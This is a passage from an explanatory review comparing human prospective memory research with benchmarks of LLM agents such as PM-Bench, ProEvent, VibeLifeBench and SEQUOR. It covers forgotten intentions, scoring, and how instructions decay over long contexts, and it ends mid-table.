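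When the user didn't mention the date, four of the five models looked it up in 157 of 168 answers (93.5%). However, the models often failed to use the result, according to a separate model that graded the answers. Of the 92 answers it could classify in which a model had checked the clock after the appointment date, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming.

Across three versions of the test, the models' written reasoning noted that the date had passed in 342 of 346 answers, but 116 of those answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that 6 May was over, then told the user to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow. The stored notes included an earlier plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day. This may have contributed to the error, since such words seem to apply to whatever day the model reads them on.

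DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 answers after checking the clock, while a later version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21. So not all language models have this weakness, although the study included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Su and colleagues also had the harness call the clock and put the result in the context before the model answered. The number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming fell from 73 to 32 out of 124. When the harness stated the current date, the appointment date and whether the appointment had passed, the number fell from 73 to 0 out of 123. A harness can compare the dates with one line of ordinary code. In the database example, the line "logging was due back on 40 minutes ago" should work better than "18:40".

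However, stating the comparison had a side effect. About half of the answers then contained words suggesting that the user had been to the appointment, which nobody had confirmed. That count included hedged remarks, so the true rate of this mistake is lower. The mistake would still be serious for an agent, because an intention whose time has passed may not have been carried out.

### A week of errands

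PM-Bench, the simulated week of errands that Liu and Gabriel published in July 2026, also requires the agent to look for some of its cues. It is based on Virtual Week, a board game that Rendell and Craik presented in *Virtual Week and Actual Week* (2000) and used to study prospective memory in older people. Each circuit of the board represents one day, during which players choose among everyday activities and have to remember errands.

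PM-Bench turns the game into text. Its week has 80 steps, with 10 to 13 each day. At each step, the agent reads a short description of a scene, chooses one of three activities, and can select any number of actions from a menu. The menu mixes real errands with decoys. The full week includes 81 errands that count towards the score and 74 decoys.

The errands have three kinds of cue. For 42 of them, the cue is in the scene itself, such as breakfast or a light on a parcel locker. Another 24 are due at a certain time, and the agent can learn the current time only by querying the clock. The last 15 depend on news in another hidden channel, such as an email or an opening on an appointments page. There are 11 hidden channels, including the clock, and the agent may query as many as it likes before it acts. Its instructions include a list of the channels and a warning that nobody will remind it to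 look.

In one step, the agent is making breakfast, and the menu includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form, picking up a hold and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due, so the due set *D*ₜ has one member. The form may be a real errand, but it isn't due until it appears on the appointments page.

To check that the week is solvable, Liu and Gabriel ran a program that looked at every necessary channel and took every due action. It completed all the errands that had not been cancelled, so no errand was missed because it was impossible.

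The menu makes the test easier than real work in one respect, because the agent doesn't have to remember the task. When it reads "Take antibiotic at breakfast", it only has to judge whether the task is due. Dana's agent would have to remember to switch logging back on without a menu listing that option.

### How the score works

At each step, the evaluator compares the due set with the set of actions that the agent chose, *D̂*ₜ. It then adds up the results for the whole week:

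TP = Σₜ |*D*ₜ ∩ *D̂*ₜ|, FP = Σₜ |*D̂*ₜ \ *D*ₜ|, FN = Σₜ |*D*ₜ \ *D̂*ₜ|.

These are the hits, false alarms and misses in the F1 formula, and Liu and Gabriel call the result Set-F1. Suppose an agent runs 50 of the 81 errands on time, misses 31, and takes 20 actions that are not due. Its score is

Set-F1 = (2 × 50) / (2 × 50 + 20 + 31) = 100/151 = 66.2%.

An agent that never acted would score zero, and one that selected every item on every menu would score low because of its many false alarms.

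The formula counts an errand run one step late as two errors, a miss at the step where it was due and a false alarm at the step where the agent acted. If the agent in the example ran one of its 31 missed errands late, its score would fall to 65.8%. It would therefore score higher by never running the errand, although most users would want it done late rather than not at all. Liu and Gabriel count late actions separately, but the headline score gives no credit for them.

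### Eight ways of running the agent

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and several sizes of Qwen3, in eight setups. The baseline is a single agent with no added help. In the ledger setup, the agent keeps a to-do list in its context and rewrites it at every step. A heartbeat is a periodic message that suggests channels to check without revealing what is in them. In one version, the agent can turn the heartbeat on or off and choose the interval. In two others, it arrives automatically, every 30 simulated minutes in one and every 60 in the other.

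In the hierarchical setup, one specialist looks for events, another for hidden conditions and a third for changes to earlier instructions. The harness runs every query they suggest, and a coordinator then decides what to do. The last two setups replay the evidence from the hierarchical setup but replace the coordinator with a majority or unanimous vote.

In the table, Set-F1 is the average over the eight models. The next three columns give the percentage of errands the agents ran on time. False alarms and queries are totals for eight simulated weeks, one per model.

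| Setup | Set-F1 (%) | Cue in the scene | Clock | Other hidden channel | False alarms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1 | 84 | 55 | 10 | 178 | 130 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8 | 80 | 45 | 2 | 134 | 118 |
| Baseline | 60.0 | 79 | 46 | 3 | 199 | 106 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 77 | 60 | 16 | 489 | 203 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 77 | 55 | 11 | 422 | 172 |
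| Hierarchical team | 45.2 | 45 | 60 | 5 | 273 | 1,661 |
| Majority vote | 37.2 | 47 | 68 | 17 | 655 | 1,661 |
| Unanimous vote | 35.3 | 39 | 49 | 3 | 279 | 1,661 |

The percentages for cues in the scene are a calculation from the published totals: the hits that each score implies, minus those for the clock and the other channels. For the hierarchical team this gives 45.2%, which is also the rate that Liu and Gabriel report. (It is a coincidence that the team's Set-F1 is the same.)

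With a single agent and no help, the models completed about four-fifths of the errands whose cue was in front of them, just under half of those that required checking the time, and almost none of those that required checking another channel. The baseline agents rarely checked, making about 13 queries each in a week of 80 steps, although 39 of the 81 errands depended on something they could see only by querying. In one of these runs, an update about a library hold made an errand due, but GPT-5.4 didn't query the channel and took no action.

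Looking more often helped with hidden cues but led to more false alarms. Under the 30-minute heartbeat, the agents ran nearly as many errands on time as under the optional one (394 against 398 by the same calculation), but they made almost three times as many false alarms. An agent that gets a message suggesting it check something may infer that there is something to do. The general instructions may have added to this effect, since they allowed an unsure agent to act ("you may still act").

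Agents with a ledger ran about as many errands on time as the baseline agents, and their advantage came from making 65 fewer false alarms. Writing down when each errand was due seems to have stopped them from acting early, but didn't seem to make them more likely to look for hidden cues.

The ledger's design may have hurt its results. It could hold only five items, while an average day had more than eleven errands, and the agent was told to keep the most urgent. The agent also had to identify each errand by its menu label, and the labels changed every day. Both rules make it harder to keep track of errands that the user mentions on one day for a later day. Agents with a ledger ran 37.5% of those on time, compared with 44.6% for the baseline. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) also reports that, on PM-Bench, the agent's own ledger missed updates that appeared in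 a record kept by the system.

The hierarchical team made about 208 queries a week per model but ran only 5% of the errands that depended on channels other than the clock. It also lost many of the easy ones, whose cues were in plain view. Liu and Gabriel conclude that turning evidence into the right set of actions is a bottleneck, as well as gathering it.

The coordinator's instructions to prefer precision and to treat a specialist's objection to an action as "strong caution" probably contributed. But the majority vote, which didn't include the coordinator, did hardly better on visible cues, so the specialists must often have failed to propose the right errand. Their prompts were to analyse the current step. If they saw little of the earlier days, that would also explain why the team ran only 10.7% of the errands carried over from one day to another.

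### How much the rankings can bear

All of these results come from one simulated week, which each model went through once in each live setup. The week has only seven errands that carry over from an earlier day and, judging by the percentages, nine that depend on a change to an earlier instruction. In a single run, one extra success raises the rate by 14 points in the first category and 11 in the second. The apparent benefit of optional heartbeats for errands from earlier days, 50% against 44.6% for the baseline, is a difference of three errands over eight runs.

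One example of a failure on changed instructions comes from a run with a 30-minute heartbeat. A message had moved an errand to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. Qwen3-32B checked the clock and took the medicine at the right time, but it left out the errand.

The optional heartbeat's lead depends on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.0% in the baseline and 71.9% with the optional heartbeat, a far larger gain than any other model's. The other seven models average 64.1% with the optional heartbeat and 65.0% with the ledger, so excluding Qwen3-8B reverses the order of the top two setups. GPT-5.4 did best with the optional heartbeat, Llama 3.3 with the ledger, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large with no help. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell how many of these differences are stable and how many are due to chance.

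The paper's abstract also mistakenly attributes the score of 65.1% to a GPT-5.4 agent. That figure is the average of all eight models, and GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1% in the same setup. The error has spread to *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026), which uses 65.1% as the best earlier result when presenting its own 82.9%, from an agent with an intention store.

The evidence is stronger for the gap between visible and hidden cues than for the rankings. The gap is very large and appears in all five single-agent setups. It is based on 15 errands for the hidden channels and 42 for the visible scenes. However, two people designed all 15 hidden-channel errands, and every model was given the same ones.

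### Timetables and silent changes

*PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) is a benchmark that bears on the same difficulty, though it doesn't separate clock times from other hidden cues. The agent reads a user's chat messages in batches and keeps the user's timetable up to date by adding, changing and deleting events. The benchmark tests whether the agent forms and revises intentions correctly, which has to happen before it can act on them, but it doesn't require the agent to attend to anything at the right moment.

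The models made more false alarms than misses, the reverse of PM-Bench's baseline. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable in 96.5% of the batches that needed no change, and made no change in 21.9% of those that needed one. GPT-5.1 made changes in only 24% of the batches that needed none, but it got only 26.7% of the timetables completely right. People got 90.5% completely right and never made a change when none was needed.

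The difference may lie in who starts the check. In PM-Bench's baseline, the agent has to decide to look, and it seldom does. In ProEvent, the harness gives the agent new messages at regular intervals and prompts it to decide what to change, much as an automatic heartbeat does. PM-Bench's automatic heartbeats also produced more false alarms than misses. A prompt that told DeepSeek-V3.2 to consider first whether it needed to respond cut unneeded changes by more than half. (Li and colleagues give the new rate as 40.8% in the text and 26.5% in the table.) According to the table, missed changes also fell, to 8.5%, so there was no trade-off between the two errors in this case.

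*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, comes closer to the problem of hidden cues. Its 200 tasks, such as planning a family trip or following a dispute with a landlord, typically last about a month of simulated time. The agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and other services. Of the 7,453 scripted events, 1,483 change something in those services without sending the agent a message or giving it a turn. For example, a flight may be delayed, and the agent will find out only if it rechecks the booking.

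Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the seven models, averaging 32.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 30.1. The score is the share of weighted checks an agent passes, and most checks concern what it left behind, such as bookings, notes and sent messages. The researchers found that the models routinely missed unannounced changes and didn't inspect the services again unless told to.

This agrees with PM-Bench, but the numbers don't isolate the effect of silent changes. Claude Opus 5 passed 32% of the checks on carrying a change through into the plan, 28% of those on keeping records, and 31% of those on safety and privacy. If silent changes were the main obstacle, the first figure should be well below the others, but it is slightly higher. The researchers grouped the checks by keywords in the checks' names, and they describe the result as indicative. A stronger test would run each task twice,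 once with the delayed flight announced and once without, and compare what the agent does about the hotel.

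## What it costs to keep an intention active during other work

An agent that keeps rechecking a flight booking uses steps it could have used for the rest of the trip. People's other work can also suffer while they have a pending intention, even when no cue to act on it appears.

### Slower responses with no cue in sight

The best-known demonstration that holding an intention slows other work is Smith (2003), *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*. People took longer to judge whether strings of letters were words while they held an intention to respond to certain words, even when the strings were not cues. Cohen, Jaudas and Gollwitzer (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, put the slowdown at about 300 to 400 milliseconds. According to *Loads and loads and loads*, people in Smith's study who slowed down more also had better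 prospective memory.

Holding an intention can also lead to more errors in other work. In *Search efforts and face recognition*, 351 people took 1.39 seconds per response and were 72% accurate while they held an intention, compared with 1.20 seconds and 75% without one.

Part of the slowdown Smith measured may come from the order in which people made their decisions. In a pilot study, Cohen and colleagues told participants to judge the word first and then consider whether it was a cue, and the slowdown fell to about 150 milliseconds. Some of Smith's participants seem to have held back an answer while they checked the word against their list.

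The main experiment gave 112 students between zero and six cue words to look for. Their judgements of real words slowed steadily as the number of cues rose, and the slowdown was significant from three cues upwards. But the students caught between 70% and 80% of the cues however many they had.

### Two explanations for the slowdown

Smith's explanation, the theory of preparatory attentional and memory processes, is that noticing a cue always uses some of a person's limited attention, which leaves less for the ongoing task. Smith and colleagues later allowed that someone might not think about an intention until the period in which it could fall due.

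According to the delay theory, which Heathcote, Loft and Remington set out in 2015, people wait a little longer before giving the routine answer, which gives information about the cue time to build up first.

Both explanations can be written in terms of evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold. In a simple version, the response time is

*t* = *t*₀ + (*b* − *a*)/*v*,

where *t*₀ is the time needed to see the item and press the key, *a* is the starting level of evidence, *b* is the threshold and *v* is the rate of accumulation. If attention goes elsewhere, *v* falls. If people become more cautious, *b* rises. Suppose *t*₀ is 0.2 seconds, *b* − *a* is 1 and *v* is 2, so that a response takes 0.7 seconds. Lowering *v* to 1.6 makes it 0.825 seconds, and so does raising *b* − *a* to 1.25.

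Average response times therefore can't distinguish the two theories, but error rates can help. A higher threshold gives the correct answer more time to overtake a wrong one, so accuracy should hold or improve. Sharing attention can make the evidence worse and the answers less accurate. The drop in accuracy from 75% to 72% in the face experiment is hard to explain by a higher threshold alone.

When researchers fitted models of this kind to simple word tasks, they mostly found higher thresholds and unchanged rates. This favours the delay theory's explanation of the slowdown, but it doesn't show whether the delay helps people remember.

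### Does waiting help?

In 2013, Loft and Remington made people wait for a tone before responding. People normally catch focal cues more often than non-focal ones, but this advantage disappeared after a wait of 600 milliseconds when the non-focal cue was a category such as animals, and after 1,600 milliseconds when it was a syllable.

Ball, Vogel and colleagues (2020), in *Wait a Second*, ran five experiments with similar forced delays. In the first four, waiting did not significantly narrow the gap between focal and non-focal cues, even when people waited 2.5 seconds. In the fifth, which had 249 participants, far more than the others, the gap narrowed from 37 percentage points with no delay to 30 with a 1.6-second delay.

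The fifth experiment also measured how well participants controlled their attention. If people with poor control miss cues because they answer too soon, a forced wait should help them most. On one measure, the wait helped the weakest and strongest quarters about equally. The weakest quarter improved from 46% to 55% on non-focal cues, and the strongest from 70% to 78%.

Across these studies and earlier ones combined, waiting had a small average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34). The benefit averaged 0.34 in the earlier studies and only 0.12 in the new ones. Ball and colleagues conclude that the delay theory is incomplete.

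Ball and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel, in which people asked to be more careful in their ongoing decisions raised their thresholds but caught no more cues than people with ordinary instructions. This addresses the possible objection that waiting for a tone is different from choosing to be careful, since a person may settle on an answer early and then sit through the delay.

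The answer also seems to depend on how demanding the ongoing task is. In *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026) had 48 people each complete 1,600 trials judging whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. On a fifth of the trials, the aircraft's speeds matched a rule for when to press a different key. The easy rule was that a speed ended in 0 or 5, and the hard rule was that the difference between the two speeds ended in 7.

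The hard rule slowed the ongoing judgements from 2.71 to 3.35 seconds and lowered their accuracy from 80.1% to 78.6%. The best-fitting model included both higher thresholds and slower accumulation, and removing the changes in accumulation worsened the fit more than removing the changes in thresholds. So people seem to divide their attention between the two tasks as well as delay their responses when the work is hard enough. Every block had one rule or the other, so the experiment compares a harder intention with an easier one and has no condition without an intention. The hard rule also required people to do a subtraction each time they checked for it.

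The multiprocess view holds that people monitor for some cues and retrieve other intentions spontaneously. It differs from Smith's theory mainly over a single focal cue, where Smith's theory still predicts a cost. *Are Preparatory Attentional Processes Necessary?* (2010) reports high performance with such a cue and takes it as evidence of spontaneous retrieval. Smith and colleagues had found a slowdown with a single conspicuous cue, but Einstein and McDaniel reply in *Prospective Memory and What Costs Do Not Reveal About Retrieval Processes* that an overall slowdown doesn't establish how people retrieved the intention. *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory* points out that the absence of a measured cost doesn't prove that nobody was monitoring.

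The evidence fits a mixture of processes better than either explanation alone. The slowdown is real, but its size is a poor measure of how much attention an intention receives.

### Formatting instructions combined with other tasks

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for similar interference in language models. The study used 90 prompts from IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or ending with a given phrase. Each prompt contained a task, usually a piece of writing, and Mittal added a second task after it: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise.

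The three models were DeepSeek-V3.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. The study used more than 8,000 prompts, and programs rather than a language model checked both the formatting and the answers.

The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the formatting instruction. The figures in brackets come from a reworded prompt with a reminder.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
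|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 (93.3) | 83.0 (92.2) | 87.8 (92.2) |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 (94.8) | 77.4 (92.2) | 86.2 (93.3) |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 (94.8) | 78.5 (91.5) | 81.9 (90.0) |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 (95.6) | 84.4 (100) | 84.4 (100) |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 (92.6) | 72.2 (100) | 70.4 (98.1) |
| News summary | 77.5 (98.4) | 78.9 (100) | 86.8 (100) |

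Compliance fell in all 18 comparisons without the reminder, and ten of the drops were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. Mittal's summary puts the drops at 2 to 21%, while the table implies 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. DeepSeek and Llama both complied more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, so more work didn't always lower compliance.

The kind of instruction mattered more than the kind of task. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with instructions to end on a certain phrase fell by 50 points, and Llama's compliance with instructions to write in JSON, a structured data format, fell by the same amount. Compliance with bans on particular words held up in all three models. Compliance with the ban on commas held up in two but fell by 11 points in DeepSeek.

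These figures are rough because each model answered only six prompts of each type, three times each, so a drop of 50 points is nine responses out of 18. The JSON instruction applies to the whole response, although Mittal describes it as taking effect at the end, so the clearest support for a special weakness at the end comes from the closing phrases.

Mittal suggests that a ban lasts because the model can apply it at every token, whereas it can add a closing phrase only after writing hundreds of tokens about something else. But a ban may also be easier to obey by accident. An arithmetic problem, for example, will rarely call for words that a user banned from an essay about music. Dana's rule against deleting anything is harder to obey by accident, because moving a database gives the agent many reasons to delete things.

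### Forgetting, or reading the instruction differently?

Some failures look less like forgetting when you read the responses. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the rap as requested and then wrote the summary, but the checker counted this as a failure because the whole response didn't end with "Peace!".

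In another case, a user asked for exactly three names for a dog as bullet points. The same model gave three, then used another list to solve the added arithmetic problem, so the checker counted seven list items. Most people would say the model had followed the instruction.

Mittal sorted 187 responses into five categories. In each response, the model got the added task right but broke an instruction it had followed without that task. Four of the categories, covering 169 responses, are cases where the model applied the instruction to only part of its output. Some of these are clear mistakes, since the user had asked for the entire reply to be in capitals or in quotation marks. In others, the model may have had good reason to think the instruction applied only to the first task. Mittal doesn't count the two kinds separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in compliance is a failure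 to keep an intention.

If Dana writes "tell me when the test copy passes" in a message about one group of tables, an agent has to decide whether she also wants to hear about the next group.

### What the reminder changed

The reworded prompt put the formatting instruction at the top under an all-caps heading and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Compliance rose to 90–100%, which was usually higher than with no added task.

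However, the new prompt also left out the original writing task. With a trivia question, for example, average responses shrank from 558 tokens to 248. The model now had one task instead of two, and the instruction clearly applied to all of the output. These changes may explain as much of the improvement as the reminder does.

Another of Mittal's experiments better isolates the effect of the final reminder sentence. It combined one, two, three or five formatting instructions with up to three arithmetic problems, with and without the reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that followed every instruction by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 30, but each condition had only ten prompts per model, so chance could explain much of that variation.

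Pepper and colleagues (2022) found that reminders helped people more when the load was high, without hurting performance on the ongoing task, but only if the reminders named both the cue and the action. Mittal's reminder named neither. A more specific one, such as "when the test copy passes, message Dana", might also work better for a model, though Mittal didn't test this.

The same experiment shows that instructions can interfere with each other. With no arithmetic to do, all three models followed a single instruction every time, but when given five at once, o4-mini followed them all in 55% of cases, DeepSeek in 65% and Llama in 95%. Some combinations were difficult for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a word limit with a fixed number of bullet points, which lowered compliance by 15 to 22 points compared with the average pair. Cohen and colleagues' students, by contrast, kept catching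 cues as the list grew, but their other work slowed down. They had only one action to perform, though, so extra cues didn't add conflicting demands.

### The cost to the arithmetic

Mittal also measured how formatting instructions affect accuracy on the added task. In arithmetic, o4-mini scored 93% on single problems without a formatting instruction and 27% on sets of three with one. The paper attributes the drop to the instruction, but the larger number of problems may also have contributed.

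| Arithmetic accuracy (%) | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, no formatting instruction | 93.3 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| One problem, with an instruction | 85.9 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| Three problems, with an instruction | 26.7 | 76.7 | 64.4 |
| Five problems, with an instruction | 53.7 | 77.8 | 61.1 |

The like-for-like drop for o4-mini is therefore 7.4 points. Mittal has no results for sets of three or five problems without a formatting instruction, and sets may be harder even without one. If a response had to get every answer right, and o4-mini solved each problem independently 93.3% of the time, it would get all three right in 81% of cases. That is far above 27%, so something else lowered the score. The instruction may have interfered, but that doesn't explain why o4-mini did twice as well with five problems as with three.

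The scoring method may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The program that marked the arithmetic took the last number in the response, so it would mark a correct solution wrong if a postscript containing a number followed it. On multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, the program looked for the words "The answer is" and then for the first capital letter from A to D. An instruction to write entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case could easily cause scoring errors. On trivia questions, where the program found answers regardless of case or position, accuracy fell by less than one point in every model.

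A small drop in performance probably remains, but its size is uncertain. Even if real, it would differ from the slowdown that Smith measured. Smith's participants slowed down on items where the cue was absent and they had nothing extra to do. In Mittal's prompts, the instruction always applied to the response that the program scored. A model that must avoid commas or write in JSON is already carrying out the instruction, which can make the arithmetic harder. Mittal's results therefore mostly show how doing two things in one response affects performance, and they provide little evidence about the effect of keeping an intention for later.

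### What a model has instead of a reaction time

For a context of a given length, a language model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, whether or not an intention is pending. It has no reaction time that a pending intention could lengthen, so any interference with its other work has to appear in some other way.

The closest equivalent to a delay is extra text. A model that reasons before it answers can use some of its reasoning tokens to review its outstanding instructions. The extra text takes time and money, and may also make the instructions harder to act on, since longer reasoning was associated with fewer reminders in the AIME experiment.

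Tool calls that check for a cue, such as the queries in PM-Bench, are like a person looking at a clock. They are the easiest overhead to count, but they occur only when the agent has to look for its cue.

The pending instruction also adds to the model's input. If Dana's request is 30 tokens long and the harness sends it to the model 300 times, it adds 9,000 input tokens. Prompt caching makes most of them cheap, but they add to the cost of running the agent even if the request never affects its output. A person doesn't use comparable resources on an intention they have stopped thinking about.

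Lower accuracy would be the equivalent of shared attention in people, but a model's attention mechanism doesn't necessarily cause it. At every step, a model calculates many sets of attention weights in parallel units called heads. Each head's weights on earlier positions add up to one, so giving weight to Dana's request leaves less for everything else. But some heads can draw on the request while others draw on the test report. Mittal proposes that representations of the task crowd out the instruction inside the model, but looked only at outputs and so can't confirm this.

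### A fairer test

Measuring how much a pending intention impairs an agent's other work would require scoring the work it does before the cue arrives. Suppose an agent inspects 200 tables for faults, and the test copy passes only after the last one. In one condition, Dana asks at the start to be told when the copy passes. In another, she makes the same request and cancels it in the next sentence. In a third, she asks the agent only to remember the wording of the request and repeat it at the end. Cohen and colleagues used a control like the third, in which participants memorised six words for a later recall test but didn't have to look out for them.

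The tables, their order, the format of the answers and the limit on tokens should be identical in every condition, and the opening messages should be about equally long. The agent should also go through the tables several times in each condition, since a single run could differ by chance. The cost in accuracy would then be

*C* = *A*(remember only) − *A*(intention pending),

where *A* is the share of tables that the agent judges correctly. The researcher would compare tokens and tool calls in the same way.

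If the agent found as many faults but wrote more before each decision, the effect would resemble a delay. If it wrote the same amount and found fewer faults, the effect would look more like shared attention. No difference would be harder to interpret, because an agent that ignored Dana's request would also show none. The researcher would have to check whether the agent sent the message when the copy passed. If it did so reliably, with no loss in its other work, it would be doing what people seem to do with a single focal cue. The researcher could then add requests one at a time to see whether the agent's work on the tables eventually gets worse, as the students' word judgements did at three cues.

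## How intentions weaken as the context grows

By the time an agent has inspected 200 tables, Dana's request to be told when the copy passes may be tens of thousands of tokens back in its context. A person with the same request would have thought about it on and off for hours, and most of us would expect it to fade. Psychologists have tested whether intentions fade, with mixed results.

### What a delay does to people

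*The effect of time delay on young adults' prospective memory* (Leung, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used much longer delays than most laboratory studies. The 69 participants judged whether each letter on a screen matched the one two places earlier, and had to press a different key whenever the letter had a green border. Everyone practised once, then did the real task immediately, a day later or a week later. The researchers gave no reminder, even to people who asked.

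| Delay | Cues answered correctly | People who responded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 21 of 23 |
| One day | 48% | 17 of 23 |
| One week | 21% | 10 of 23 |

Some people lost the intention completely, but even those who responded at least once caught only about half of the cues after a week, compared with about 79% when there was no delay. The published procedure includes no final question about the instruction, so some participants may have forgotten what the green border meant. Participants also did many other things during the week, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time.

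The findings conflict for delays measured in minutes. Leung and colleagues cite Hicks, Marsh and Russell (2000), where people did better after 15 minutes than after two and a half, and McBride and colleagues (2011), where performance with non-focal cues fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Ma and Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Episodic Future Thinking on Prospective Memory in Older Adults*, found a significant difference between delays of 5 and 20 minutes.

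One reason for the conflict may be that researchers fill the delay in different ways. Zhang, Tang and Liu (2017), in *The Effect of Task Duration on Event-Based Prospective Memory*, separated the delay before the ongoing task from the delay within it. Their 223 students learned to press a key when they saw the word "frog" or "tortoise", spent 3, 9 or 15 minutes on a preliminary task, and then began the ongoing task, matching colours. The first cue appeared 3, 9 or 15 minutes into the colour task. Students performed best when it came after 3 minutes, and about equally badly after 9 and 15. The length of the preliminary task made no significant difference. Martin, Brown and Hicks (2011), in *Ongoing task delays affect prospective memory more powerfully than filler task delays*, also found that performance fell with a longer delay in the ongoing task, but it was slightly better after a longer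 preliminary task.

Zhang, Tang and Liu also fitted a statistical model that separates being ready to respond from being able to tell the cue words from other words. When the time students spent matching colours rose from 3 to 9 minutes, the estimate for readiness fell from 0.46 to 0.30, while the estimate for recognising the cue words stayed at 0.96 or 0.97. The readiness estimate for 15 minutes is unclear because the published figure lies outside its confidence interval.

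Interruptions make people forget intentions more often, even when they don't lengthen the delay. In *Delaying Execution of Intentions* (2004), McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues asked 40 students to press a key after seeing a red screen, but to wait until their current task ended 5, 15 or 40 seconds later. The length of the wait had no significant effect on how often they forgot. On some of the 40-second trials, the students had to turn to a folder of puzzles for 10 or 20 seconds and then go back to the computer. They forgot to press the key more often on these trials, though the total wait was the same. The longer interruption was no worse than the shorter one. Ball (2013) found that an interrupting task hurt performance more in people with low working memory capacity (the ability to keep information in mind while using it).

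What people do during a delay therefore seems to matter at least as much as how long it lasts. To test whether interruptions affect agents the same way, a researcher could keep the amount of text fixed and vary only how often the agent has to switch tasks.

### How more text could dilute an instruction

Time alone makes no difference to a model. If the harness sends the same context a minute or a week later, the model does the same calculation. But text accumulates between an instruction and its cue.

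The attention formula suggests how extra text could weaken an instruction. Suppose that Dana's request is a single token, that its score is 8 higher than the score of every other token, and that the *n* other tokens all score the same. The request then gets the weight

*w* = *e*⁸ / (*e*⁸ + *n*).

Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981, the request gets about 0.50 of the attention when *n* is 3,000, 0.23 when *n* is 10,000 and 0.03 when *n* is 100,000. Its share falls because the attention is divided among more tokens, even though its own score stays the same.

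Real models need not behave like this. To keep a weight of 0.50, the request's lead over the other tokens has to equal the natural logarithm of *n*, which is 8.0 for 3,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. Raising the lead by 3.5 points therefore offsets a 33-fold increase in text, and training on long documents could teach a model to do this. The calculation covers only one of a model's many attention heads. Later tokens can also carry the request forward, because the model can attend to it while processing them.

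The lead also depends on how closely the current text matches the request. The calculation therefore describes a way dilution could happen, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Fifty turns of conversation

Researchers took some time to test whether models keep following instructions over long conversations. Conversations in MT-Bench, an influential 2023 benchmark, had two turns, and those in MT-Eval (2024) and MultiChallenge (2025) had 10 to 12. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) showed that models' recall of facts depends on where the facts appear in a long prompt, but it did not test instruction-following.

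Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 50 turns in *SEQUOR*. They collected 1,446 rules, such as "Don't use any pronouns", from real conversations and wrote 200 sequences of everyday questions for a simulated user to ask. Eleven models answered the questions under seven arrangements of rules, which gave 1,400 conversations per model. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, one of the eleven, judged whether each answer followed all the rules in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

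| Rules in force | Average fall | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | About 11% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% partly reflects the test getting harder, since an answer had to satisfy one rule at the start and three by the end. But models also did worse when given three rules one at a time than when given all three together, so gradual accumulation itself seems to hurt performance.

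Some of the decline may have occurred because the model could no longer see the rule. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the harness dropped the oldest turns, possibly including a rule from the first turn. The last row of the table avoids this problem because every rule in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns, but accuracy in that row still fell by 27% on average.

In the most informative experiment, a new rule replaced the old one every 10 turns of a conversation. Each time, accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The total amount of text therefore matters less than how far back the instruction is or what has come since, because a rule introduced at turn 41 should otherwise have started with lower accuracy. After each replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had at the start, perhaps because the context was by then full of answers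 written under other rules.

### Prohibitions that fade

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested a setting closer to an agent's work. In 4,416 runs, 12 models helped debug a simulated web application. At the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. The user made a few specific requests and then kept asking the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against the rules.

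Gamage recorded results for each rule separately in four models. The table shows the percentage of summaries that followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, in the condition without added material.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
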